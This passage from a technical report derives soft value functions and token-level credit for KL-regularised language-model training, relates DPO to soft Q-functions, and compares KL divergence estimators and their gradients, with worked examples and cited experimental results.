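Let $V(s)$ be the optimal soft value of a prefix $s$, which is the highest achievable expected value of future reward minus future regularisation. For a complete response, no choices remain, so $V$ equals the reward $r(x,y)$. Let $Q(s,w)$ be the soft Q-value, the same quantity after the policy has chosen token $w$ at prefix $s$. When the only reward comes at the end, $Q(s,w)=V(sw)$, where $sw$ is the prefix with $w$ appended.

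With the KL penalty alone, the policy at prefix $s$ picks a distribution $p$ over the next token and then continues optimally:

$$V(s)=\max_p\sum_w p(w)\Big[Q(s,w)-\beta\log\frac{p(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)}\Big].$$

This is the problem that the previous section solved, with tokens in place of responses and $Q$ in place of the reward. The solution therefore has the same form,

$$\pi^*(w\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)\exp(Q(s,w)/\beta)}{\sum_{w'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(w'\mid s)\exp(Q(s,w')/\beta)},$$

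and the maximum is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the denominator:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_w\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,w)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a logarithm of averaged exponentials. The soft value approaches the largest Q-value among tokens with nonzero probability under the reference as $\beta$ goes to zero, and the average Q-value under the reference as $\beta$ grows.

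Substituting the equation into itself until the end of the response removes the recursion. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the result as

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the reference model's own completions of the prefix. In principle, one could compute the soft value of any prefix by sampling completions from the reference and scoring them, without training anything.

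Rare successes make the soft value hard to estimate from samples. Suppose the reference completes a prefix correctly once in a thousand attempts, and $\beta=0.1$. The average reward is 0.001, but the soft value is $0.1\log(0.999+0.001\,e^{10})\approx 0.314$, nearly all of it from the one success. About 90% of the time, a hundred sampled completions would contain no success, and the estimate would be zero. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that the sampled estimate is too low on average, even though the average of exponentials inside the logarithm is unbiased.

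An entropy bonus changes the bracket in the maximisation to $Q(s,w)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)-\tau\log p(w)$, with $\tau=\alpha+\beta$ as before. The same derivation gives

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_w\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)^{\beta/\tau}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,w)}{\tau}\Big),\qquad \pi^*(w\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)^{\beta/\tau}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,w)-V(s)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the entropy-only recursion, which Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018) derived in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* from a target distribution over whole sequences, proportional to the exponential of the reward. They looked for next-token distributions whose product equals this target. Infinitely many Q-functions produce these distributions, because adding the same constant to every token's Q-value at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged. To choose one, they required the Q-value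 of ending the sequence to equal the immediate gain in score. The resulting Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation without discounting.

### From one final reward to a credit for each token

With the KL penalty alone, taking the logarithm of the optimal policy gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)}=Q(s,w)-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the token. Since $Q(s,w)=V(sw)$ for a reward paid only at the end, it is also the change in soft value that the token causes. Adding these changes along a response cancels every intermediate value, and only the two ends remain:

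$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(x,y)-V(x).$$

The starting value $V(x)$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$, so this is the whole-response formula for the target distribution again, except that the single number at the end of the response is now divided into a credit for each token. The credit is positive where a token raises the value of the partial response, negative where it lowers it, and zero where every continuation would earn the same reward.

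With both regularisers, $\tau\log\pi^*-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sums over the tokens to $r(x,y)-V(x)$. The plain log-ratio no longer does, because the entropy bonus also encourages randomness unrelated to the reward.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "a" and "b", and every response is exactly two tokens long. Under the reference policy, the first token is "a" with probability 0.8. The second token is "b" with probability 0.1 if the first is "a", and 0.5 if the first is "b". The reward is 1 if the second token is "b" and 0 otherwise. With $\beta=0.5$, this reward multiplies the weight of a response ending in "b" by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2\approx 7.389$.

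Working backwards, the soft values after the first token are

$$V(a)=0.5\log(0.9+0.1\times 7.389)\approx 0.247,\qquad V(b)=0.5\log(0.5+0.5\times 7.389)\approx 0.717.$$

At the start,

$$V(\text{start})=0.5\log\big(0.8\,e^{0.247/0.5}+0.2\,e^{0.717/0.5}\big)\approx 0.5\log(1.311+0.839)\approx 0.383.$$

The optimal policy chooses "b" first with probability 0.839/2.150 ≈ 0.39, about twice the reference's 0.2, although the first token itself earns no reward. After "a", it chooses "b" with probability 0.739/1.639 ≈ 0.451, so the response "ab" has probability 0.610 × 0.451 ≈ 0.275. The whole-response formula multiplies the reference probability, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, by 7.389 and divides by $Z=2.150$, which also gives 0.275.

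| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Credit of first token | Credit of second token | Total credit | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 0 | −0.136 | −0.247 | −0.383 | 0.335 |
| ab | 0.08 | 1 | −0.136 | 0.753 | 0.617 | 0.275 |
| ba | 0.10 | 0 | 0.334 | −0.717 | −0.383 | 0.047 |
| bb | 0.10 | 1 | 0.334 | 0.283 | 0.617 | 0.344 |

Both successful responses have a total credit of 1 − 0.383 = 0.617, but it is split differently between their tokens. In "ab", the first token is a poor start and has negative credit, so the second token receives more than 0.617. In "bb", the first token receives over half of the total.

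The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.095 nats at the first token and 0.377 nats at the second, averaged over the two possible first tokens. By the chain rule, the total is 0.472 nats. As another check, the policy's expected reward is 0.619, and 0.619 − 0.5 × 0.472 ≈ 0.383, which matches the starting value.

Using ordinary values instead of soft ones gives a different policy. If the reference wrote the second token, the expected reward would be 0.1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b". Using these values in the exponential makes the probability of starting with "b" 0.357 instead of 0.39. The odds of "bb" to "ab" are then 1.09 to 1, but the KL-only optimum should preserve the reference's odds of 1.25 to 1 because the two responses have equal rewards. If one instead uses the best reward still attainable, both first tokens have the value 1, since a "b" can always follow, and the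 probability of starting with "b" stays at the reference's 0.2. That calculation ignores the KL penalty for forcing a "b" after an "a".

Zhang notes that reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage usually does not produce the whole-response optimum. His token-level method still targets the reweighted policy, as one improvement step from the policy that collected the data. Ordinary advantages can be estimated from final rewards alone, whereas the whole-response optimum requires the soft value at every prefix.

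### A preference-trained model as a soft Q-function

The derivation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats each response as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the trained model still encodes a soft Q-function over tokens.

Their definition of Q differs slightly from the one above. They fold the reference into it, as $\tilde Q(s,w)=Q(s,w)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)$, so that the optimal policy is

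$$\pi^*(w\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\tilde Q(s,w)/\beta)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(\tilde Q(s,w')/\beta)}.$$

A language model has the same form. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and a softmax exponentiates and normalises the logits to give probabilities. At sampling temperature $\beta$, the logits take the place of $\tilde Q$. Given any logits, one can also solve the Bellman equation for the token rewards that would make them optimal. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this correspondence between reward functions and optimal Q-functions is one-to-one, and conclude that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

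That conclusion is weak by itself, since it also holds for an untrained network. Preference training ties the implied reward to data. In the Bradley–Terry model, telescoping replaces each response's total reward with a sum of token log-ratios plus $V(x)$. The $V(x)$ terms cancel, as $Z$ did before, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. Fitting whole-response preferences therefore also fits a set of token rewards, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

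To test whether these token rewards were meaningful, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had been offered a salary of 38,000 after a job interview. They took a correct summary of this post and changed the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else, although the training data had no labels for individual tokens. They describe this evidence as qualitative, and it rests on a few examples.

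The identity also implies that searching for likely text under the trained model amounts to searching for text with high regularised reward. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, which the paper interprets as over-optimisation of the implied reward.

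A further consequence explains something that had puzzled users of DPO: the probability of the preferred responses often falls during training. Averaged over the reference's own choice of token, the implied reward at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

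which starts at zero and becomes negative once the two policies differ. For the first token of the example it is −0.042. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses are typical reference text and their average log-probability has to fall. The gap between preferred and rejected responses can still widen. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the implied rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

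### Non-unique rewards and unfinished training

The token rewards that explain a policy are not unique. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix that is zero for complete responses, and replace the reward of each token by

$$r'(s,w)=r(s,w)+\Phi(sw)-\Phi(s).$$

The added terms telescope, so they shift the total for every response to a prompt by the same constant and change neither the optimal policy nor the predicted preferences. In the two-token example, a reward of 0 for the first token and 1 for a final "b" has the same optimum as the credits in the table, which come from setting $\Phi=V$ before the end of the response. Adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix is another way to make this kind of change. It changes the Q-values and the rewards they imply, but not the probabilities.

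The log-ratio does not depend on $\Phi$, because the shift lowers $Q(s,w)$ and $V(s)$ by the same amount. We can therefore use a trained model alone to measure how much better one token is than another at the same prefix, but not how good the prefix is. Zhang notes that recovering absolute values requires a separate estimate of $V$.

A more serious limit applies before training finishes. Every policy is optimal for some reward, but the log-ratio equals the soft advantage for the developer's chosen reward only if the policy is optimal for that reward. Do and colleagues prove that a policy's log-ratios match its own soft advantages at every prefix and token if and only if it is the optimal policy. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio in the example is zero, yet starting with "b" already raises the expected reward from 0.18 to 0.5, an advantage of 0.32.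 A later section describes algorithms that use this mismatch as a training signal.

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers treat log-ratios as credit without this guarantee. The methods they studied have a copy of the model reread a response with extra information, such as a solution or a critique, and score each token by comparing its probability under different contexts. The formula resembles the one above, but a model that has read a hint need not be the soft-optimal policy for any reward of interest.

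On competition mathematics with the gpt-oss-20b model, the scores compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one. Their AUC, the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one, was 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Five ways of adding the scores to training gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, against 64.2% for training on the final outcome alone. On biology questions, with the Qwen3-8B model and the correct answer as the extra information, the AUC was between 0.813 and 0.924, and training with the scores increased held-out accuracy by 26.8–28.0%. The two settings differed in several respects, so these results do not show why the scores helped in only one of them, but they do suggest that checking the scores against outcomes is a sensible first step.

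### Where the token and sequence views part

The equivalence requires undiscounted sums and deterministic transitions. Common changes to either one alter the optimum, sometimes while the rest of the training code looks the same.

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives the KL terms at later tokens less weight, so their sum is no longer the sequence KL. The token identity becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r(s,w)+\gamma V(sw)-V(s)$, and the intermediate values no longer cancel when summed over tokens. In the two-token example, $\gamma=0.9$ lowers the probability of starting with "b" from 0.39 to 0.368, and the odds of "bb" against "ab" fall from 1.25 to 1.14 even though both have the same reward. The effect is much larger for long responses. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward at the thousandth token has a weight of about 0.00004 at the first. Brown and colleagues therefore use $\gamma=1$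 for language models, although they present their method for any discount factor.

**Averaging the loss over tokens.** Dividing a batch's loss by its total number of tokens mostly rescales the step size. The effect of dividing by each response's own length depends on which terms are divided. Dividing only the KL penalty gives the objective $r-(\beta/T)\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a response of length $T$. Among responses of that length, the optimum is the one for a coefficient of $\beta/T$. A nominal $\beta$ of 1 becomes 0.1 for ten-token responses and 0.001 for thousand-token responses, so long responses can drift much further from the reference for the same gain in reward.

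If the weight $1/T$ instead multiplies a squared error between log-ratios and rewards, the optimum can stay the same. Zhang proves that such a loss is still zero at the exact target if the baseline for each prompt uses the same weights. The weights then affect only which errors a network reduces first and, if it cannot represent the target, which errors remain.

**Length normalisation of scores.** The token credits of a response sum to $r(x,y)-V(x)$ whatever its length, so their average shrinks in magnitude as the response gets longer. Two correct answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, have the same total, but their averages differ by a factor of ten. Ranking responses by average credit therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

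Errors can accumulate when approximate token scores are summed. A constant error of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens, ten times the reward for a correct answer. Averaging limits that error to 0.01 but shrinks the credit of one decisive token from 1 to 0.001. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no weighted sum with non-negative weights avoids both problems at every sequence length.

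Appending a token has only one possible result, but calling a search engine or running a program may have several. Suppose a model's only option is to call a tool that succeeds half the time. The reward for success is 1, and $\beta=0.5$. The whole-trajectory formula reweights the tool's behaviour along with the model's, so it would give success a probability of $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx 0.88$, which no policy can achieve. The soft Bellman equation remains valid if $Q(s,w)$ is the average of $V$ over the tool's possible outputs. As Zhang explains, this version keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and changes only the policy.

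### Tempering tokens and tempering sequences

An entropy bonus raises the reference probability of each whole response to the power $\beta/\tau$, whereas a sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately. The two differ because the sampling temperature does not account for what follows each token.

With no reward and $\alpha=\beta$, the power is one half. Applied to the two-token reference, the two operations give:

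| Response | Reference | Whole response flattened | Each token flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| ab | 0.08 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| ba | 0.10 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| bb | 0.10 | 0.179 | 0.167 |

Flattening whole responses preserves their order of probability, but flattening each token can change it. In this example, it makes "ab" as likely as "bb", and a power of one third would make "ab" the likelier of the two. The difference comes from the first token, which is "b" with probability 0.359 under the whole-response version and 0.333 under the token version. The second token is more uncertain after "b", and the soft value includes the entropy bonus for that uncertainty when the first token is chosen. The token version has no such term. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues drew the same distinction for robots, between randomness at the current step and randomness over the whole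 future.

The difference between squaring whole-response probabilities and squaring next-token probabilities grows with the number of continuations. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and one has a single continuation while the other has a hundred, all equally likely. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole responses leaves the second token with about 1% of the total. Squaring and renormalising each next-token distribution, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, leaves the two first tokens equally likely.

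Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, derive a correction that brings the token version closer to the whole-response version. To raise a model $p$ to the power $1+\kappa$ as a whole, they use

$$\tilde p(w\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\big\{(1+\kappa)\log p(w\mid s)-\kappa\,H(\text{future}\mid sw)\big\},$$

where $H(\text{future}\mid sw)$ is the entropy of everything that the model might write after $w$. A positive $\kappa$ sharpens the model and takes probability away from tokens that lead to uncertain continuations. A negative $\kappa$ flattens it and favours those tokens.

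One derivation expands the whole-response version to first order around $\kappa=0$. The other uses the regularised objective, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and the model itself as the reference. With a KL coefficient of $1/\kappa$, the target is proportional to $p\exp(\kappa\log p) = p^{1+\kappa}$. The soft value of a prefix is then approximately the negative of its future entropy, so the correction corresponds to $V$ in the Bellman equation.

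For the flattened two-token reference, $\kappa=-0.5$. The original model's future entropies are 0.325 nats after "a" and 0.693 nats after "b". Correcting with these entropies raises the probability of starting with "b" from 0.333 to 0.375. Correcting with the adjusted model's entropies, which Cao and colleagues use in their definition, raises it to 0.348. The exact probability is 0.359, between the two.

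The correction was meant to fix a fault in text generation. A model is entropy-calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its log loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to human text. Cao and colleagues measured models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters and found that the entropy per token of base models rose as they generated more text, while their log loss on human text stayed roughly level. Sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, so the models covered less of what people write.

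Tempering whole responses can calibrate a model without that drawback, but normalising the tempered distribution requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that the token-level correction achieves the same result in polynomial time, if one can train accurate predictors of future entropy. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, and many sampled continuations to train each predictor, and they describe it as impractical.

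## Estimating the KL penalty and its gradient from sampled text

The formulas so far assume that the KL divergence between policy and reference is known, but for a large language model the sum over all possible responses is far too long to compute. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient exact methods exist only for very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata. The divergence at a single prefix is a manageable sum over the vocabulary, but the sequence KL averages such sums over every prefix that the policy might reach.

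Developers therefore estimate the penalty from sampled responses. Training uses the penalty's gradient rather than its value, so an estimate of the penalty that is correct on average can still change the weights in the wrong way.

### Three estimators

For a response $y$ drawn from the policy, let $\rho=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Most training code uses one of three functions of this ratio, which go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

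$$k_1=\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\log\rho+\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

The average of $k_1$ under the policy is the KL divergence by definition, so $k_1$ is unbiased. Its individual values are negative whenever the reference gives the response more probability than the policy does, which makes the estimate noisy. $k_2$ squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces a bias that is small when the two distributions are close.

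The extra term in $k_3$ has an average of zero, because $\sum_y\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)=1$. It is a control variate, which means that adding it to $k_1$ leaves the average unchanged and is meant to cancel some of the noise. $k_3$ is never negative, because $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$.

The yes-or-no example from the first section shows how much the estimates depend on the policy's distance from the reference. The reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of a single estimate.

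| Policy's probability of "yes" | True KL | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 ± 0.1986 | 0.0199 ± 0.0041 | 0.0201 ± 0.0055 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

Near the reference, $k_3$ is about 1/36 as noisy as $k_1$. At 0.9, $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$, and $k_2$ is 23% too low.

Amini and colleagues compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ over whole responses. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats. Single-sample estimates with $k_1$ had a standard deviation of 0.16, while those with $k_3$ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. $k_3$ did worse because of negative reviews, which the trained model rarely wrote but to which the original model assigned high probability. For these, $1/\rho$ is enormous, so a few samples dominate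 the average. Amini and colleagues attribute the apparent bias to numerical instability. For some prompts the variance of $k_3$ can be unbounded. GRPO applies $k_3$ to one token at a time, where ratios are less extreme than over a whole response.

Their own estimator samples only the prefixes. At each prefix in a sampled response, it computes the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and adds up the results. This method, called Rao–Blackwellization, is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than $k_1$. In the film-review test, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. It needs no extra passes through the network, because the model already computes a probability for every token, but the code has to store those probabilities.

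The lower variance also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator at values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. The lower-variance estimator produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a wrong gradient

The average of an estimator $k(y)$ depends on the weights in two ways. The value of $k$ for a given response changes, and so do the probabilities of the responses. The product rule gives one term for each:

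$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The first is the path-wise term and the second is the score-function term. Automatic differentiation treats sampled responses as fixed data, so adding $k$ to the loss gives only the path-wise term. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the score-function term, because the policy gradient treats the value of $k$ as a constant.

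Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator does as a loss. The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, whose average is $\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=0$, since the probabilities always sum to one. A $k_1$ loss therefore has no regularising effect, whatever the value of $\beta$, and only adds noise. It also follows that the entire gradient of the KL lies in the score-function term,

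$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\rho\;\nabla\log\pi(y)],$$

which is exactly what subtracting $k_1$ from the reward produces.

Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log\rho\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. For a single draw, then, the estimator with the biased value has the correct gradient. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-1/\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The first part averages to zero, and the factor $1/\rho$ turns the average over the policy's samples into one over the reference:

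$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. It comes entirely from the control variate, a term that is supposed to affect only the noise. Multiplying that term by any constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate unbiased but also multiplies the gradient by $\lambda$. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularising effect incidental and treat the practice as a bug.

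For the policy that says "yes" with probability 0.9, the gradients with respect to the log-odds of "yes" are:

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

The correct gradient is 0.198. A positive gradient means that minimising the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference. Using $k_3$ in the loss gives a gradient in the right direction but twice the correct size. Using it in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already produces "no" too rarely, and $k_3$ assigns a penalty of 2.39 to "no" and only 0.14 to "yes", so the update makes "no" even rarer. Using $k_3$ in both places gives the correct gradient because it includes both terms of the product rule.

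Published descriptions of this result can look contradictory because they name the KL directions differently. Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ the reverse KL, while this report and Shah and colleagues call it the forward KL. Descriptions of a $k_3$ loss as minimising the reverse KL and as minimising the forward KL can therefore refer to the same gradient, so it is safer to check the order of the arguments.

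### The optimum under a k3 loss

Moving towards the reference under either divergence leads to the same place if there is no reward. With a reward, the two penalties have different optima. For a single choice, maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ under the constraint that probabilities sum to one gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)},$$

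where the constant $\lambda^*$, larger than any reward, makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward enters through a fraction instead of an exponential.

In the earlier example with three answers, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rewards were 0, 1 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the intended optimum gives the wrong answer a probability of 16.9%, and the forward-KL optimum gives it 23.8%. At $\beta=0.1$ the relative gap is much larger, with 0.007% under the intended optimum and 5.8% under the forward-KL optimum. A developer who tunes $\beta$ using the exponential formula will therefore misjudge the effect of a $k_3$ loss.

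Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on a problem with 100 possible choices, which was small enough to compute both optima. With correct gradients, the policy got closer to the intended optimum as the number of samples per update increased. With a $k_3$ loss, its distance from that optimum levelled off, and it approached the forward-KL optimum instead. When they removed the reward and minimised only the divergence, the policy drifted further from the reference policy with a $k_1$ loss.

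### A token's effect on later prefixes

An early token affects the KL penalty at later positions as well as its own, because it becomes part of their prefixes. Many implementations leave this effect out of the gradient because they compute a penalty at each token, treat its prefix as fixed and differentiate the sum.

Suppose a policy matches the two-token reference from the last section except when the first token is "a", which both choose with probability 0.8. After "a", the policy writes "b" with probability 0.451 instead of the reference's 0.1, a divergence of 0.408 nats. A sum of token losses has no effect on the first token's probability, because the two distributions agree there. But only "a" leads to a penalty on the second token, so the gradient of the sequence KL with respect to the log-odds of "a" is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.408 ≈ 0.065, and the correct penalty makes "a" less likely.

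Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio at token $t$, with $s_t$ as its prefix, the full gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\log\rho_u\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Tang and Munos call the sampled version the cumulative estimator. Each token's coefficient is the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, just as a return in reinforcement learning adds up later rewards. Log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out because a token cannot influence them. Including them would not change the average, but removing them eliminates nearly half of the terms and their noise. A $k_2$ loss at each token keeps only that token's own log-ratio ($u=t$), which amounts to discounting all later penalties to zero. A $k_3$ loss at each token averages forward-KL gradients over prefixes sampled from the policy, whereas the sequence-level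 forward KL would use prefixes sampled from the reference, so it does not give even part of the gradient of either sequence divergence.

Applying $k_2$ to the log-ratio of the whole response avoids the omission. Ou, Han and colleagues did this in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order and so have no convenient next-token probabilities. They replaced the log-probability of a response with a lower bound and compared the estimators as losses on Sudoku puzzles. Training with $k_2$ was stable and reached the highest reward, while the reward fluctuated and then fell to zero with $k_1$ and stayed low with $k_3$. They attribute the $k_3$ result to its exponential, since the log-ratio of a response grows with its length. For example, a log-ratio of −10 makes $1/\rho$ about 22,000.

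For ordinary language models, how much a wrong gradient harms training depends on how far the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. At $\beta=0.001$, a $k_3$ loss and a correct token-level gradient reached similar rewards at similar divergences. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two gradients to agree in direction. The two gradients are also close in the yes-or-no example at 0.6, where they are 0.097 and 0.100. A $k_1$ loss gave the least reward for a given divergence.

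They then used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to match it, so the two started far apart. A $k_3$ loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while the correct token-level gradient lowered it. Sequence-level gradients lowered it faster, and faster still with variance reduction, either from the cumulative estimator or from subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples. This kind of training, called on-policy distillation, now commonly uses $-k_1$ as a reward for each token, as Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*.

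### Four placements compared

Shah and colleagues tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions on language models. They first checked the gradients on a small model of binary sequences, whose exact gradient they could calculate, and found low bias only for $k_1$ in the reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training problems with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used five responses per prompt from the current policy, each at most 1,024 tokens long.

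| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Sequence-level reverse KL | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every KL coefficient except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting reports for 0.1. When its training was stable, Qwen performed much as it did with no KL term, as a zero average gradient implies. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability.

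They compared the two stable settings on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over 32 samples per question and three training runs. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, accuracy with $k_1$ in the reward was 6.21% higher in mathematics and 19.06% higher in the sciences than with $k_3$ in the loss. These gains are relative, so the larger one would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics, at 15.94%, than in the sciences, at 3.65%. Both models therefore did better with $k_1$ in the reward, but the results do not show that its advantage is generally greater in unfamiliar subjects. Larger values of $\beta$ lowered performance in both settings.

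The same $\beta$ does not regularise the two settings equally, since they use different divergences and only one counts later tokens. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$ with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which separates the choice of estimator from the correctness of the gradient. Both versions beat $k_3$ in the loss alone, as did $k_1$ in the reward alone. Of these, $k_1$ in the reward alone did best in mathematics, and $k_3$ in both places did best in the sciences. This suggests that the missing part of the gradient matters more than the choice between $k_1$ and $k_3$, although the evidence comes from one model at one setting. The cause of the improvement is still unclear. The policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss kept a lower forward KL, and the one with $k_1$ in the reward had lower entropy, but Shah and colleagues say that neither difference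 explains the gap in accuracy.

They also ran asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the weights, so the responses come from an outdated policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, at $\beta=0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where higher levels allow older samples. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, and unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, $k_3$ in the reward or no KL term. The MATH-trained model again scored higher on every evaluation with $k_1$ in the reward.

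A KL term did not always help. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to predict program inputs and outputs, using samples from the current policy and $\beta=0.1$, the run without a KL term did best. The section on exploration discusses whether to keep the term at all.

### Samples from an older policy

Even without asynchronous processors, PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and a plain average over them no longer estimates the current policy's divergence. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ still gives a non-negative divergence on such samples, but it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

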